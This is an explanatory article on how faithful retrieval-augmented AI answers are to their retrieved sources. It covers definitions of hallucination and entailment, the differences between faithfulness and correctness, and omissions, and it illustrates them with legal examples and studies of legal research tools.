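# Faithfulness of generated answers to retrieved sources, and why it matters in law

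## What is a faithful answer?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions with a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. A RAG system searches a collection of documents for text relevant to the question, then gives the model that text and has it write an answer. The answer is faithful if a reader could infer every claim in it from the retrieved text. A faithful answer can still be false, because the documents may be wrong or out of date.

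Lawyers have particular reason to care whether an answer is faithful to its sources. A statement of law is of little use without a statute or judgment to support it, and legislatures often amend statutes and courts often overrule judgments. Legal publishers now sell research tools that generate answers from retrieved sources.

### From the question to the answer

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how the operator, before anyone asks a question, cuts the documents into passages of a workable size and builds an index over them. If the documents are cut after a fixed number of words, a passage can end in the middle of a thought, and in a statute that may put a rule in one passage and its exception in the next.

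A program called the retriever searches the collection for the passages that best match a question. Some retrievers match words, which works well for names and identifiers but misses passages that make the same point in different words. Others turn the question and the passages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then pick the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Many systems do both. The system may then reorder the passages or remove some. The remaining passages and the question go into the prompt, which is the text the model receives as input, and the model writes its answer. The passages in the prompt are called the retrieved context, and an answer is faithful or unfaithful to them, not to the whole collection.

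In newer "agentic" systems, the model decides whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. The context then builds up over several searches, but the question is still whether the answer follows from it.

An invented example will make this concrete. A tenant asks when the landlord has to return the deposit and what the landlord may keep. The retriever finds this passage:

> A landlord shall return the deposit within 30 days after the tenancy ends. The landlord may deduct the cost of damage, but not of ordinary wear.

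The model's answer contains four claims, a claim being the smallest statement in an answer that one can check by itself:

1. The deposit is due within 30 days.
2. The landlord may deduct the cost of damage.
3. The landlord may not deduct the cost of repainting that ordinary wear has made necessary.
4. A landlord who returns the deposit late owes the tenant double.

The fourth is not in the passage.

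### What the model brings from memory

Claims that aren't in the retrieved context can come from the model itself. Training adjusts a language model's parameters, a very large set of internal numbers, until the model predicts text well. In the process, the model retains much of what the text contained. Researchers usually call this retained information parametric knowledge; a plainer name is model memory.

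Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) gave RAG its name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They joined a 400-million-parameter model, tiny by present standards, to a searchable copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, split into 21 million passages of 100 words. This second memory was useful because engineers could inspect it and replace it with a newer copy without retraining the model.

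A model relying on memory alone cannot know about events after its training, and even the largest models struggle to retain facts that rarely appear in the training text (Es, James and colleagues, 2023, *Ragas*). In law, this means that a model cannot know about an amendment passed last month and may not have retained a town's own deposit rule, because hardly anyone has written about it.

A model with retrieval can still answer from this memory. Lewis and colleagues tested their system on questions that people had typed into a search engine. When no retrieved document contained the correct answer, the system still got 11.8% of the questions right, whereas a system that can only copy out retrieved text would have scored zero. They counted this as an advantage, which it is in a quiz. Some of those answers may have drawn on partial clues in the documents and others presumably came from memory,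 but the figure doesn't separate the two. In another test, the system wrote about Hemingway's novels. Once it had produced the first word or so of a title, it no longer relied on any particular document, and the model without retrieval could complete "The Sun" to *The Sun Also Rises*.

Tang and colleagues observe that a model can score well on a RAG test either because it already had the knowledge or because it relied on the evidence in the prompt. A good score alone therefore doesn't show whether an answer rests on its sources.

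Recalling facts and keeping to a source are also separate skills. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from Google, scores models on factual questions answered from memory and, separately, on long answers that must keep to a supplied document. OpenAI's o3 scored 57.1% on the first test and 36.2% on the second, while Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% and 62.1%. Newer models have since replaced both. The two tests may not be equally hard, so it is more useful to compare the models on each test. Each model beat the other by about 26 points on one of them. How much a model knows is therefore a poor guide to how closely it will keep to a statute in its prompt.

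### Hallucination

Hallucination is the usual word for, roughly, a claim that a model makes without basis, but researchers disagree about which basis counts. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model whose prompt includes a sentence placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while one who works on general question answering might not, because it is true.

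According to Liu and colleagues, the term "hallucination" entered the field through machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Work on summarization then used it for content that the document didn't support. When people began asking models questions without supplying a document, the term widened to cover almost any fluent falsehood. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, from 2025, separates the two senses, defining a faithfulness hallucination as output that departs from the prompt or supplied context and a factuality hallucination as output that conflicts with what is known about the world.

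Even the narrower sense leaves open how to classify claims that the documents neither support nor contradict. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, a RAG system is asked to name the capital of Freedonia, a country in a Marx Brothers film. The retrieved page says the country is fictional and has no real capital. The model names one anyway and adds that the population is two million. Under their definition, the capital is a hallucination but the population is not, because its truth is unknown. Under the older definition from work on summaries, both are hallucinations. Two teams can therefore report different hallucination rates for the same answers, so readers need to know which definition a team used to interpret its rate.

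### Where the definition comes from

That older definition comes from *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020). The paper counts a summary as hallucinated if any part of it lacks support in the document, except for paraphrase and anything a reader could infer. It divides hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which misrepresent material from the document, and extrinsic ones, which add material from outside it. One example uses a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. One system's summary mentioned "former London mayor Sadiq Khan", which is an intrinsic hallucination because Khan's name was in the article but the summary got his position wrong. Another system dated the election to 2016, which was correct but still an extrinsic hallucination because the year was not in the article.

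Maynez and colleagues had three annotators judge each summary of 500 BBC articles. The annotators agreed on at least one hallucinated word in 73% to 79% of the summaries from each of four systems, all now long obsolete, and in 77% of those written by the BBC's own journalists. The journalists' summaries were the opening sentences of the articles and often included true information that the rest of the text left out, which the measure counted as hallucination. Maynez and colleagues held that a summary may draw on background knowledge if the result is factual, though they acknowledged that the field had not agreed on this. That allowance would have excused few of the systems' extrinsic hallucinations, since over 90% of them were wrong.

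In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) introduced a test called Attributable to Identified Sources, which a person can apply to almost any sentence and any source. A sentence *s* is attributable to a source *P* if an ordinary reader would affirm the statement "According to *P*, *s*".

A sentence must make sense by itself before it can be tested. "He was 25 years old" cannot be tested until someone fills in from the surrounding conversation that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. One must also fix the time at which a sentence applies, because "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" was false until late 2016. This matters in law because rules hold from one date to another. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately avoid judging factuality, so the test does not cover whether the source itself is right.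 They leave the quality of the source to a separate assessment.

Es and colleagues then applied the idea to RAG in Ragas, a software framework for evaluating RAG systems. In their notation, a system given a question *q* retrieves a context *c*(*q*) and generates an answer *a*(*q*). They call the answer faithful if its claims "can be inferred from the context", so one can check faithfulness without knowing the correct answer to *q*. The software has a language model split the answer into claims and check each one, then reports the share that pass.

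This is stricter than what Maynez and colleagues wanted for summaries. A true addition from memory is welcome in the first line of a news story but counts against a RAG answer. Es and colleagues reason that the retrieved context should be able to justify the answer, and a reader who checks the passage for an addition from memory will not find it there. They mention law as a field where this consistency with the sources is highly important, because its information is "constantly evolving".

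The definition is now used well beyond the paper. The Ragas software's current documentation page, *Faithfulness*, illustrates it with a context that describes Albert Einstein as a German-born physicist, born on 14 March 1879. One can infer from this that Einstein was born in Germany, but not that he was born on 20 March. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, a resource for people who build and use AI systems, describes faithfulness in almost the same terms.

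### Other names for it

*RAGBench* (Friel, Belyi and Sanyal, 2024), a collection of 100,000 RAG examples for testing evaluation methods, uses the term "adherence", explicitly as a synonym for answer faithfulness, groundedness and attribution. The four terms are interchangeable for most purposes, but papers define them slightly differently, and the differences affect the scores. *RAGBench* gives each answer a single yes or no, so one unsupported claim makes the whole answer fail, while Ragas reports the share of claims that are supported.

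Groundedness can be judged against a larger body of text than the retrieved context. Datta, Mitchell and Taly (2023), in *Grounding*, a Stanford lecture, call a response grounded in a collection if every claim in it is attributable, by the "according to" test, to some document in that collection. If the retriever misses a statute in the collection and the model correctly reproduces its rule from memory, the answer is grounded in the collection but unfaithful to the retrieved context. For RAG answers, however, they recommend checking against the retrieved passages, which removes the difference in practice. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) uses a still broader definition and accepts any verifiable external reference as a ground.

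Attribution is the loosest of the four terms. In *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) complain that practitioners treat attribution scores as interchangeable when they measure different things. Some indicate whether a passage is the source of a sentence, or is at least on the same topic. Others indicate whether a human reader would judge that the passage supports the sentence. Only the second kind concerns faithfulness. The deposit passage, for example, is on topic for all four claims in the tenant's answer, including the one about owing double.

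The word "faithful" has a second meaning in research on explaining how models work, where an explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its output. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) applies this meaning to citations. In this sense, a citation is unfaithful if the model did not use the cited document to produce the claim, even if the document fully supports it.

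## When can a claim be inferred from a passage?

Researchers don't agree on how much inference a faithful answer may require of its reader, and the wording varies even within one paper. Es and colleagues write "can be inferred" in their definition, but "supported" in their instruction to the model that checks each claim. Their instruction for a simpler method they tested for comparison penalizes claims that "cannot be deduced". A passage can support a claim quite well even if the claim can't be deduced from it.

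### Entailment in logic

In logic, a passage entails a claim if the claim cannot be false while the passage is true. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of entailment. Formal entailment does not depend on what ordinary words mean. "Tom is tall and thin" formally entails "Tom is thin" because the same would hold for any name and any two adjectives. Semantic entailment holds if, with the meanings of the words fixed, the claim is true in every possible world where the passage is true. "Tom is thin" semantically entails "Tom is not overweight", but only because of what "thin" and "overweight" mean.

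Logic is a poor guide to what people infer from text. Korman, Mack and colleagues point out in *Defining Textual Entailment* (2018) that a contradictory text logically entails everything. For example, if Oswego both is and is not the capital of New York, it follows that El Paso is the capital of Texas. This can matter for RAG because a retriever may return both the old and the amended version of a section, one giving the landlord 30 days and the other 21, with nothing to show which is current. By strict logic, any answer would follow from that context.

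Every theorem also follows logically from the axioms, even if nobody has proved it yet. But some inferences that everyone makes are not logically valid. "There are Algerians in Paris" does not logically entail "There are Algerians in France", since Paris could have belonged to another country.

### What a reader would conclude

Researchers who build language software have mostly worked with a looser relation, called textual entailment. Under the definition Ido Dagan and colleagues wrote for a series of competitions that began in 2005, a text entails a hypothesis if a reader would typically infer from the text that the hypothesis is most likely true. Annotators could accept inferences that were "very probable (but not completely certain)", according to guidelines quoted in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020). They could also assume common knowledge, such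 as that a country's president is one of its citizens. Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis (2009), in *A Survey of Paraphrasing and Textual Entailment Methods*, describe the reader as someone who "reads (and trusts)" the text, so a text can entail a claim even if both are false.

One of the guidelines for annotators was to ignore tense, because the text and the hypothesis might come from different times. This would be dangerous in law, where "the landlord had 30 days" and "the landlord has 30 days" may describe different statutes.

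"Most likely true" is also too loose a test. Korman and colleagues give the example of John, who entered a raffle with a million tickets. A reader would rightly infer that John most likely lost, but the text leaves open who won. Similarly, if a passage reports that nine in ten appeals of some kind fail and that Ms. Smith has appealed, a research tool should not answer that she lost.

Korman and colleagues therefore drop the reference to probability. In their definition, a text entails a claim if a typical reader would be justified in inferring it. They write "would be justified in inferring" instead of "would infer" because readers don't draw every inference they would be justified in drawing. Someone who reads that Charles was enjoying a relaxing bath rarely concludes that Charles has no morbid fear of bathing.

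### The "According to" test

In the test that Rashkin and colleagues devised, a claim passes if a reader would affirm "According to *P*, *s*". Their formal definition has the reader affirm the sentence "with a chosen level of confidence", so whoever runs the test decides how strict it is. In their own study, they set the level high. They told annotators to assume nothing beyond what the text conveys, and to reject an answer that was misleadingly worded, left out important context or changed even a slight detail. For example, if the document dates the opening of the New York subway to 1904, an answer of "late 1904" fails.

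Nine full-time annotators in Hyderabad rated the answers in two stages, with five annotators on each item. They first saw the answer and any conversation before it, but not the source, and decided whether they could understand everything in the answer. If they could, they then saw the source and decided whether it supported all of the information in the answer. An answer failed if even one detail was unsupported.

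Rashkin and colleagues hid the source at first because people use whatever is in front of them to fill in a vague sentence. For example, the first claim in the tenant's answer, "The deposit is due within 30 days", leaves out when the 30 days start. Someone who has just read the statute supplies "after the tenancy ends" without noticing the gap. The tenant, who has not read the statute, might count from the day they asked for the money.

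The annotators also had to complete any claim that depended on the text around it, such as "He was 25 years old". Linguists call the completed version an explicature. The missing words have to come from the question or the rest of the answer, not from the source, because otherwise the annotator would be correcting the answer while grading it.

The annotators were fairly consistent. Across four datasets, two annotators agreed on whether the source supported the text 88% to 92% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, ranged from 0.69 to 0.79. Two of the researchers, acting as experts, also rated 50 examples from each of two datasets. Individual annotators matched the experts' verdict on support for 86% of news summaries and 78% of conversational answers.

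When the annotators and experts disagreed, the experts were usually stricter. For example, only the annotators accepted a passage about "adams" as support for a claim about John Adams. The two groups agreed much less on whether a news summary was understandable, with 60% agreement and an alpha of about zero.

Agreement would probably be lower in law, because the annotators could set aside any source that took expert knowledge to understand. Google's grounding test has a similar gap. Cheng and colleagues report that its designers avoided requests that called for expert knowledge or for mathematical or logical reasoning. Few legal questions would remain after both exclusions.

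### Hard cases

A checker labels a claim supported if the context implies it, contradicted if the context implies it is false, and unsupported if the context does neither. Most of the difficulty is in telling supported claims from unsupported ones.

Paraphrase is the easiest case. By any reasonable test, "The landlord must give the deposit back within 30 days" can be inferred from "A landlord shall return the deposit within 30 days". But entailment can hold in only one direction. "John bought a novel" entails the more general "John bought a book", but not the reverse. With rules, the general statement often entails the specific one instead. A duty on all landlords entails a duty on landlords of furnished flats, but not the reverse. A model that shortens a statute by dropping "furnished" therefore makes a broader claim than the statute supports.

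A claim can depend on outside knowledge or assumptions even when its arithmetic is correct. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, three films run 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The reader must know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three figures refer to the theatrical versions. Legal deadlines have the same problem. Thirty days after a tenancy ends on March 1 is March 31, but if that is a Sunday, a rule in another statute may move the deadline.

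Some conclusions need two passages. Suppose one section defines "landlord" to include a tenant who sublets, and another requires landlords to return deposits within 30 days. The conclusion that a subletting tenant must return a deposit within 30 days follows only from both sections together. *RankJudge* (2026), a method for generating tests of models that act as judges, explicitly counts a conclusion drawn from combined passages as grounded, even if no single sentence contains it. The conclusion also follows under strict logic, provided the definition governs the deposit section. A program that compares each claim with one passage at a time will miss this inference.

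The opposite mistake is to split the answer too finely. Rashkin and colleagues had annotators judge whole summaries because two statements can each be faithful and still mislead when put together. *Gaps or Hallucinations?* (Hou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2024), a study of legal analysis written by language models, gives a legal example. A model wrote that one military court had found that a forfeiture rule violated the constitutional ban on retroactive punishment, and that "similarly" another court had found no violation. The first decision had essentially reversed the second. A checker that splits the passage into one claim about each case does not test whether the two decisions were similar.

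The standards differ more on the use of background knowledge. Textual entailment allows it, while Rashkin and colleagues told their annotators to avoid it as far as possible. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025), a benchmark of generated summaries, has a separate class for claims that a checker can verify only with outside knowledge. For Korman and colleagues, whether one sentence entails another depends on the audience. "Ferrous sulfate heptahydrate is green" entails "FeSO₄·7H₂O is green" for chemists, who know that these are the same substance, but not for most other people. Likewise, a lawyer who reads a published decision of the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit can infer that it binds federal trial courts in California, but a tenant probably can't.

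In law this allowance needs a limit. A housing lawyer may know that late landlords owe double, and so find the fourth claim in the tenant's answer obvious. But the lawyer is then supplying the rule from memory, as the model did, and the passage contains nothing about a penalty. It seems reasonable to let the reader supply the calendar, the meanings of words and perhaps the hierarchy of courts, but not a rule of law.

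Much of a statute's meaning depends on modal verbs such as "shall" and "may". "The landlord shall not deduct the cost of wear" is a prohibition, and "the landlord may not deduct the cost of wear" normally restates it. But "the landlord may not return the deposit on time" could be either a prohibition or a warning that the deposit might be late. Replacing "shall" with "should" turns a duty into advice. Similarly, "the landlord may deduct the cost of damage" does not imply that the landlord must or will do so. A lawyer should accept only the substitution that keeps the prohibition, though a casual reader could accept them all.

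Negative claims are difficult because the passage may not address them. Korman and colleagues observe that people who read "most of the passengers survived" infer that some died, though the sentence would still be true if everyone had lived. Similarly, a reader who learns that a landlord may deduct the cost of damage might infer that the landlord may not deduct unpaid rent. Lawyers sometimes read a list in a statute as complete, but under a strict test the claim about rent is unsupported, and the next section of the statute may well contradict it.

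A later exception can also cancel an inference that the earlier text supported. Korman and colleagues quote a children's book, *The Giving Tree*, in which "the tree was happy" comes just before "But not really". A statute might give all landlords 30 days and add, several sentences later, that the section does not apply to holiday lets. A checker therefore has to read the whole context, not just the sentence that best matches the claim. The *RankJudge* instructions avoid part of the problem by leaving out negative claims unless the context directly contradicts them, on the ground that absence is hard to verify. A checker who took this literally might never examine the third claim in the tenant's answer, about what the landlord may not deduct.

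Judgments often contain statements that the judge does not accept. In a Puerto Rico bankruptcy case that Hou and colleagues reproduce, the debtor, Adrián Bonilla Montalvo, argued that meeting an obligation had been legally and physically impossible. The judge set out the argument and then rejected it. "According to the judgment, the debtor argued that performance was impossible" is therefore true, while "According to the judgment, performance was impossible" is false, although almost all the words match. Rashkin and colleagues borrow a useful question from the ethics handbook of the US broadcaster NPR: would the source agree with this interpretation? For a judgment, the source is the court, not a dissenting judge or a party whose argument the judgment recites.

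The hardest case is a conclusion that applies a rule to facts. Suppose the tenant adds that six years of sunlight have faded the living-room walls, and the system answers that the landlord may not charge for repainting them. The rule comes from the passage and the facts from the tenant, but the judgment that six years of fading is ordinary wear comes from neither.

### Strict or loose?

In the original deposit answer, the first two claims meet both standards once the starting date for the 30 days is filled in. The fourth, about owing double, fails both. The only disputed claim is the third, that the landlord may not deduct the cost of repainting made necessary by ordinary wear.

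The passage forbids deducting the cost "of ordinary wear" and does not mention repainting. A typical reader would take that cost to include the work of repairing wear, so the claim passes the loose test. It fails formal entailment, which ignores what "repainting" means. Under semantic entailment, the claim follows if "cost of ordinary wear" means the cost of repairing wear, but not if it means only the property's loss of value, as a landlord's lawyer might argue.

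The argument for a strict standard is that readers can check the result. Each inference a checker allows can let in the checker's own knowledge unnoticed, and Rashkin and colleagues found that raters inevitably draw on such knowledge as the material becomes more complex. A strict standard also catches dropped qualifiers and altered verbs, which are small changes in wording that make a large difference in court.

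One argument for a looser test is that people want their questions answered. The tenant asked what the landlord may keep, and an answer that only repeats the words "ordinary wear" leaves the tenant to work out whether that includes paint. Another is that strict tests reject a good deal of competent human writing. Rashkin and colleagues applied theirs to highlights that journalists had written for their own CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, and only 54% of the understandable ones passed. But some of the highlights failed because they added facts that were not in the article, as the BBC journalists' summaries did, so this is weaker evidence for a looser test than it first appears.

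Existing tests mix the two standards. The *RankJudge* instructions require that the context "directly" support a claim but also allow "reasonable inferences". The original version of Google's test, described in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), fails a whole response for one ungrounded claim but exempts claims that "do not require grounding". How strict such a test is depends heavily on which claims its judges exempt.

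### Can legal analysis be faithful?

Legal analysis applies rules to facts that the rules don't mention, so it might seem to fail a strict test. Hou and colleagues ask instead when machine-written analysis is acceptable. In the task they studied, a model receives a US judgment up to a certain point, and an excerpt from each case that the judge went on to cite, and writes the next paragraph. They call any difference from the judge's paragraph a "gap". A gap need not be an error, because lawyers can write a sound analysis in many ways and even Supreme Court justices disagree about the law.

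Under their scheme, a paragraph is unacceptable if it misstates a cited case, cites the wrong cases, or departs from the instructions or the earlier text. It is acceptable if it only organizes the material differently and its claims remain "logically and factually sound". They included a law professor and labeled 40 paragraphs written by GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, both now old models.

One paragraph they accepted continues the Puerto Rico judgment, which concerned interest on $3,000 that Bonilla owed. The model cited an excerpt from another bankruptcy case as consistent with the proposition that bankruptcy does not alter a creditor's right to interest. The excerpt concerns a mortgage lender's right to rent, which the lender keeps only if it took possession before the bankruptcy filing or applies to the court. A strict checker would call the model's claim unsupported, while a lawyer might call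 it an argument by analogy. A careful lawyer would say that it was an analogy and mention the conditions.

The same paragraph cites *Butner v. United States*, a Supreme Court case, for the principle that state law usually determines property rights in bankruptcy. The excerpt from *Butner* that the model received does not contain this principle, but the excerpts from the two other cases quote it. The claim is therefore faithful to the context as a whole, but the excerpt from the case it cites does not support it.

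The paragraph ends by awarding Bonilla's creditor 6% annual interest. The judge had already reached that conclusion in the text given to the model, so the model didn't need to apply the rule to the facts itself. The example shows how much latitude the annotators allowed, but it is poor evidence that a model can apply law to new facts faithfully.

Hou and colleagues then had a model label 1,000 more paragraphs, and it found hallucinations in about 80% of them. Their definition of hallucination includes repetition, informal style and badly formatted citations, so the 80% figure does not measure how often inference failed. The model found misused, missing or invented citations in about 61% of the paragraphs. Both figures are approximate because the model tended to find too many faults.

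A strict test still allows some legal analysis. If the prompt contains the rule, the facts and a statement that facts of this kind fall under the rule, the conclusion follows by deduction. Usually that last statement is missing, and it is often what the parties are arguing about. A strict test then rejects the conclusion, however good the reasoning. A loose test may accept it, but where judges could reasonably differ, it may also accept the opposite conclusion.

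Testing the parts of the analysis separately is more useful. An answer's account of the rule should meet the strict standard, including its verbs and exceptions. The answer should present its application of the rule to the facts as a judgment, with reasons that the reader can dispute. Even then, a checker who approves each step can't assume that the conclusion follows from the passage. Korman and colleagues show that a long chain of obvious inferences can end in a claim that no ordinary reader would be justified in drawing from the starting text.

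For the tenant with the faded walls, a faithful answer would be that the landlord may not deduct the cost of ordinary wear, and that six years of fading probably counts as ordinary wear, though the passage does not define the term. The tenant can check the rule against the statute and knows that the landlord may dispute whether the fading is ordinary wear.

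## How does faithfulness differ from factual correctness?

Suppose the legislature has shortened the deadline from 30 days to 21 since the deposit passage was written. Suppose also that another section of the statute, which the retriever missed, makes a landlord who returns the deposit late pay the tenant double. The answer's first claim, that the deposit is due within 30 days, still follows from the passage but is now false. Its fourth claim, that a late landlord owes double, is true, but the passage does not support it.

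The claims about damage and ordinary wear are supported and true. For the last combination, suppose no law requires the landlord to pay interest on the deposit, but the model had also written that the landlord owes it.

| | True under the law in force | False under the law in force |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported by the passage** | The landlord may deduct the cost of damage. | The deposit is due within 30 days. |
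| **Not supported by the passage** | A landlord who returns the deposit late owes double. | The landlord owes interest on the deposit. |

A claim can be true even when the passage contradicts it. If the model had used the amendment from its training data and written "21 days", its answer would have been legally correct but unfaithful to the passage.

If the claim about repainting counts as supported, the original answer, with its four claims, scores 75% for both faithfulness and correctness, although a different claim fails each test.

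### How often the two come apart

Butler and Butler (2026), in *Legal RAG Bench*, scored answers to 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria for both faithfulness and correctness. The systems searched 4,876 passages from a manual for judges. An answer was correct if it implied the reference answer that experts had written. It was faithful, or "grounded", if the retrieved passages supported it, whether or not those passages were relevant. A language model, GPT-5.2, graded the answers.

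With a retriever built on an OpenAI model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave grounded answers to 96% of the 100 questions but correct answers to only 77%, so at least 19 answers were faithful and wrong. The retriever had found the passage that the question was written around in only 52% of cases. With a better retriever, which found it in 86%, correctness rose to 95% and groundedness fell to 95%. Butler and Butler founded the company that makes the better retriever, which is a reason for caution about the ranking of retrievers, but the gap between groundedness and correctness appeared with a competitor's product.

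Groundedness can also change while correctness stays nearly the same. With a retriever built on a Google model, replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.2 lowered groundedness from 92% to 82% but correctness only from 75% to 73%.

Outside law, *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) compared 113 configurations of RAG systems and found a correlation of −0.01 between how well a configuration retrieved and how faithful its answers were. A system can stick closely to the wrong documents and still score well on faithfulness. Answering correctly does not prove that a system is faithful either. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) examined search agents trained by rewarding correct answers. One of them answered about as well as its rivals but scored below them on almost every measure of faithfulness. Those measures covered the agents' intermediate reasoning, so they are only indirect evidence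 about the faithfulness of final answers.

Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law*, counted all four combinations claim by claim. They asked 317 questions about the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Luxembourg's civil code. Software split each answer into claims and compared every claim with the retrieved passages and with a reference answer. For GPT-5 with a retriever that matches meaning, the averages on the GDPR questions were as follows:

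| | In the reference answer | Not in the reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported by the retrieved passages** | 50.9% | 34.8% |
| **Not supported** | 8.6% | 5.6% |

The table is better evidence that the two comparisons give different results than that over a third of the claims were faithful but false. Das and colleagues counted a claim as incorrect whenever the reference answer did not imply it. The retrieved passages came from the GDPR itself, and a claim that follows from its text is unlikely to misstate it. Many of the claims counted as faithful but incorrect were probably true but irrelevant, or more detailed than the reference answer. Others may not have been supported at all, since a legal expert disagreed with about 15% of the software's "supported" verdicts on GDPR claims.

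Comparing faithfulness with correctness also requires checking that the faithfulness score measures whether the retrieved text supports the answer. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used a score that penalizes only claims that contradict the context. Answers written with no retrieved text had nothing to contradict, so they scored 0.978, compared with about 0.90 for answers written with retrieved text.

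### When a faithful claim must be true

A claim that validly follows from the retrieved context is true if that context is true, current and applicable to the question. A faithfulness check tests only whether the claim follows from the context, not whether the context meets those three conditions.

The guarantee is weaker when the standard of inference is looser. A claim that passes only the looser test is probably but not certainly true, and the uncertainty adds up over a long answer. Ten independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, have only about a 60% chance of all being true.

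**The context is false.** In *When Context Misleads*, Jin, Yang and Chen (2026) gave five language models questions along with passages that contained a wrong answer. They warned the models in the prompt that the context might be misleading and told them to prefer the truth. On one set of questions, Qwen2.5-14B answered 91.5% correctly without a passage and 42.0% correctly with the false passages. Across all five models and three sets of questions, 57.9% of the answers repeated the falsehood. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) found that when all the retrieved text was false, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 abandoned a previously correct answer in over half of cases.

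Most of these models are small or old, and stronger ones may be less likely to follow false passages. But a model that departs from a false passage is less faithful to its context, since a perfectly faithful system would repeat the errors in its documents.

Choosing trustworthy sources is a separate skill from representing them accurately. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, examined 761,495 citations by ten systems that search the web. They scored whether the answer represented the cited page accurately and whether that kind of page was suitable for the subject. A personal blog, for example, would be unsuitable for a medical question. About 31% of the citations misrepresented the page and 27% pointed to an unsuitable one. GPT-5 misrepresented the page in 42% of its citations but chose an unsuitable page for only 8%, while a Claude Haiku model misrepresented only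 12% but chose unsuitable pages for 30%. Someone who chose between these two systems by faithfulness alone would have picked the Claude model, which cited unsuitable pages more often, although such pages can still be correct.

**The context does not apply.** If the deposit passage were the current law of the neighboring state, the 30-day claim would follow from a true and current document but still be wrong for the tenant. Sometimes no applicable document exists. In *Hallucination-Free?*, a test of commercial legal research tools, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) asked LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real decision by a different judge. The retriever had probably matched the fictional judge's first name to the plaintiff's surname. The answer was also unfaithful to the document, because it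 credited the decision to Wilgarten.

**The context is not current.** This was the problem with the 30-day claim. Checking the document's date or status may not be enough, because a decision that is still valid can describe a precedent that a higher court has since overruled. This happened when Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law.

**The source does not support the claim.** Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, another of the tools, cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for the rule that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has recovered part of the money. The Court had held the opposite. The same tool reported that the court in *Bragg v. Linden Research* had recognized users' intellectual property in what they made in the online game *Second Life*. The court had only described an announcement by the defendant, Linden, which ran the game.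 Both decisions were real and relevant, and a faithfulness check that carefully compared them with the answers would have exposed the errors. Such a check can miss the problem when the document itself is false, inapplicable or outdated.

When one of the conditions fails, the claim may still happen to be true. For example, the neighboring state might have the same deadline. A missing source is therefore a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't by itself show that the claim is false.

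### What the answer leaves out

The guarantee covers the claims in the answer but not its omissions. Suppose the deposit passage had a third sentence saying that a landlord who sends no list of damage within 30 days may deduct nothing. The model could leave this out and still write, almost in the words of the statute, that the landlord may deduct the cost of damage. A tenant who never received a list would wrongly conclude that the landlord can keep the money.

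A strict checker that compares the claim with the whole passage might reject it as too broad, but one that looks for a sentence to support each claim would pass it. If the retriever never found the third sentence, no comparison with the retrieved context could reveal the omission.

In a similar example, Lexis+ AI cited *Byrd v. State* when describing a Missouri law that made sleeping or camping on state land without permission a misdemeanor. The Missouri Supreme Court does describe the law in that judgment, but then strikes it down, which the answer did not mention. Magesh and colleagues counted this as a hallucination, although their scheme is otherwise lenient about omissions and labels an accurate answer correct even if it only partly addresses the question.

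Language models are poor at noticing what is missing. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested this on medical notes, which software now drafts from recordings of consultations. They built 500 pairs of notes that were identical except for one error. In 298 pairs, the flawed note omitted a fact from the consultation, and in the other 202 it added or altered something. A model then scored each note against the transcript, using eight different designs for the task. Depending on the design, it scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs with an addition or alteration, but in only 50% to 63% of pairs with an omission, where guessing would get 50%. Fox and colleagues point out that an omission leaves no text for the model to check. They also cite another study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, so the weakness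 may be particular to machines.

Rewording the instructions did not help much. Having the model first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note helped more. Even so, the better of two such methods flagged only 37% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6% of the complete ones.

For a RAG answer, the equivalent would be to list the conditions and exceptions in the retrieved passages and check whether the answer mentions each. This is hard because a good answer leaves out most of what the retriever finds, so someone has to decide which omissions matter. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the importance of the same medical details without written criteria, the models agreed little more than chance would predict. Exceptions may be easier to single out in a statute, where words such as "unless" and "except" often introduce them, but the study did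 not test that.

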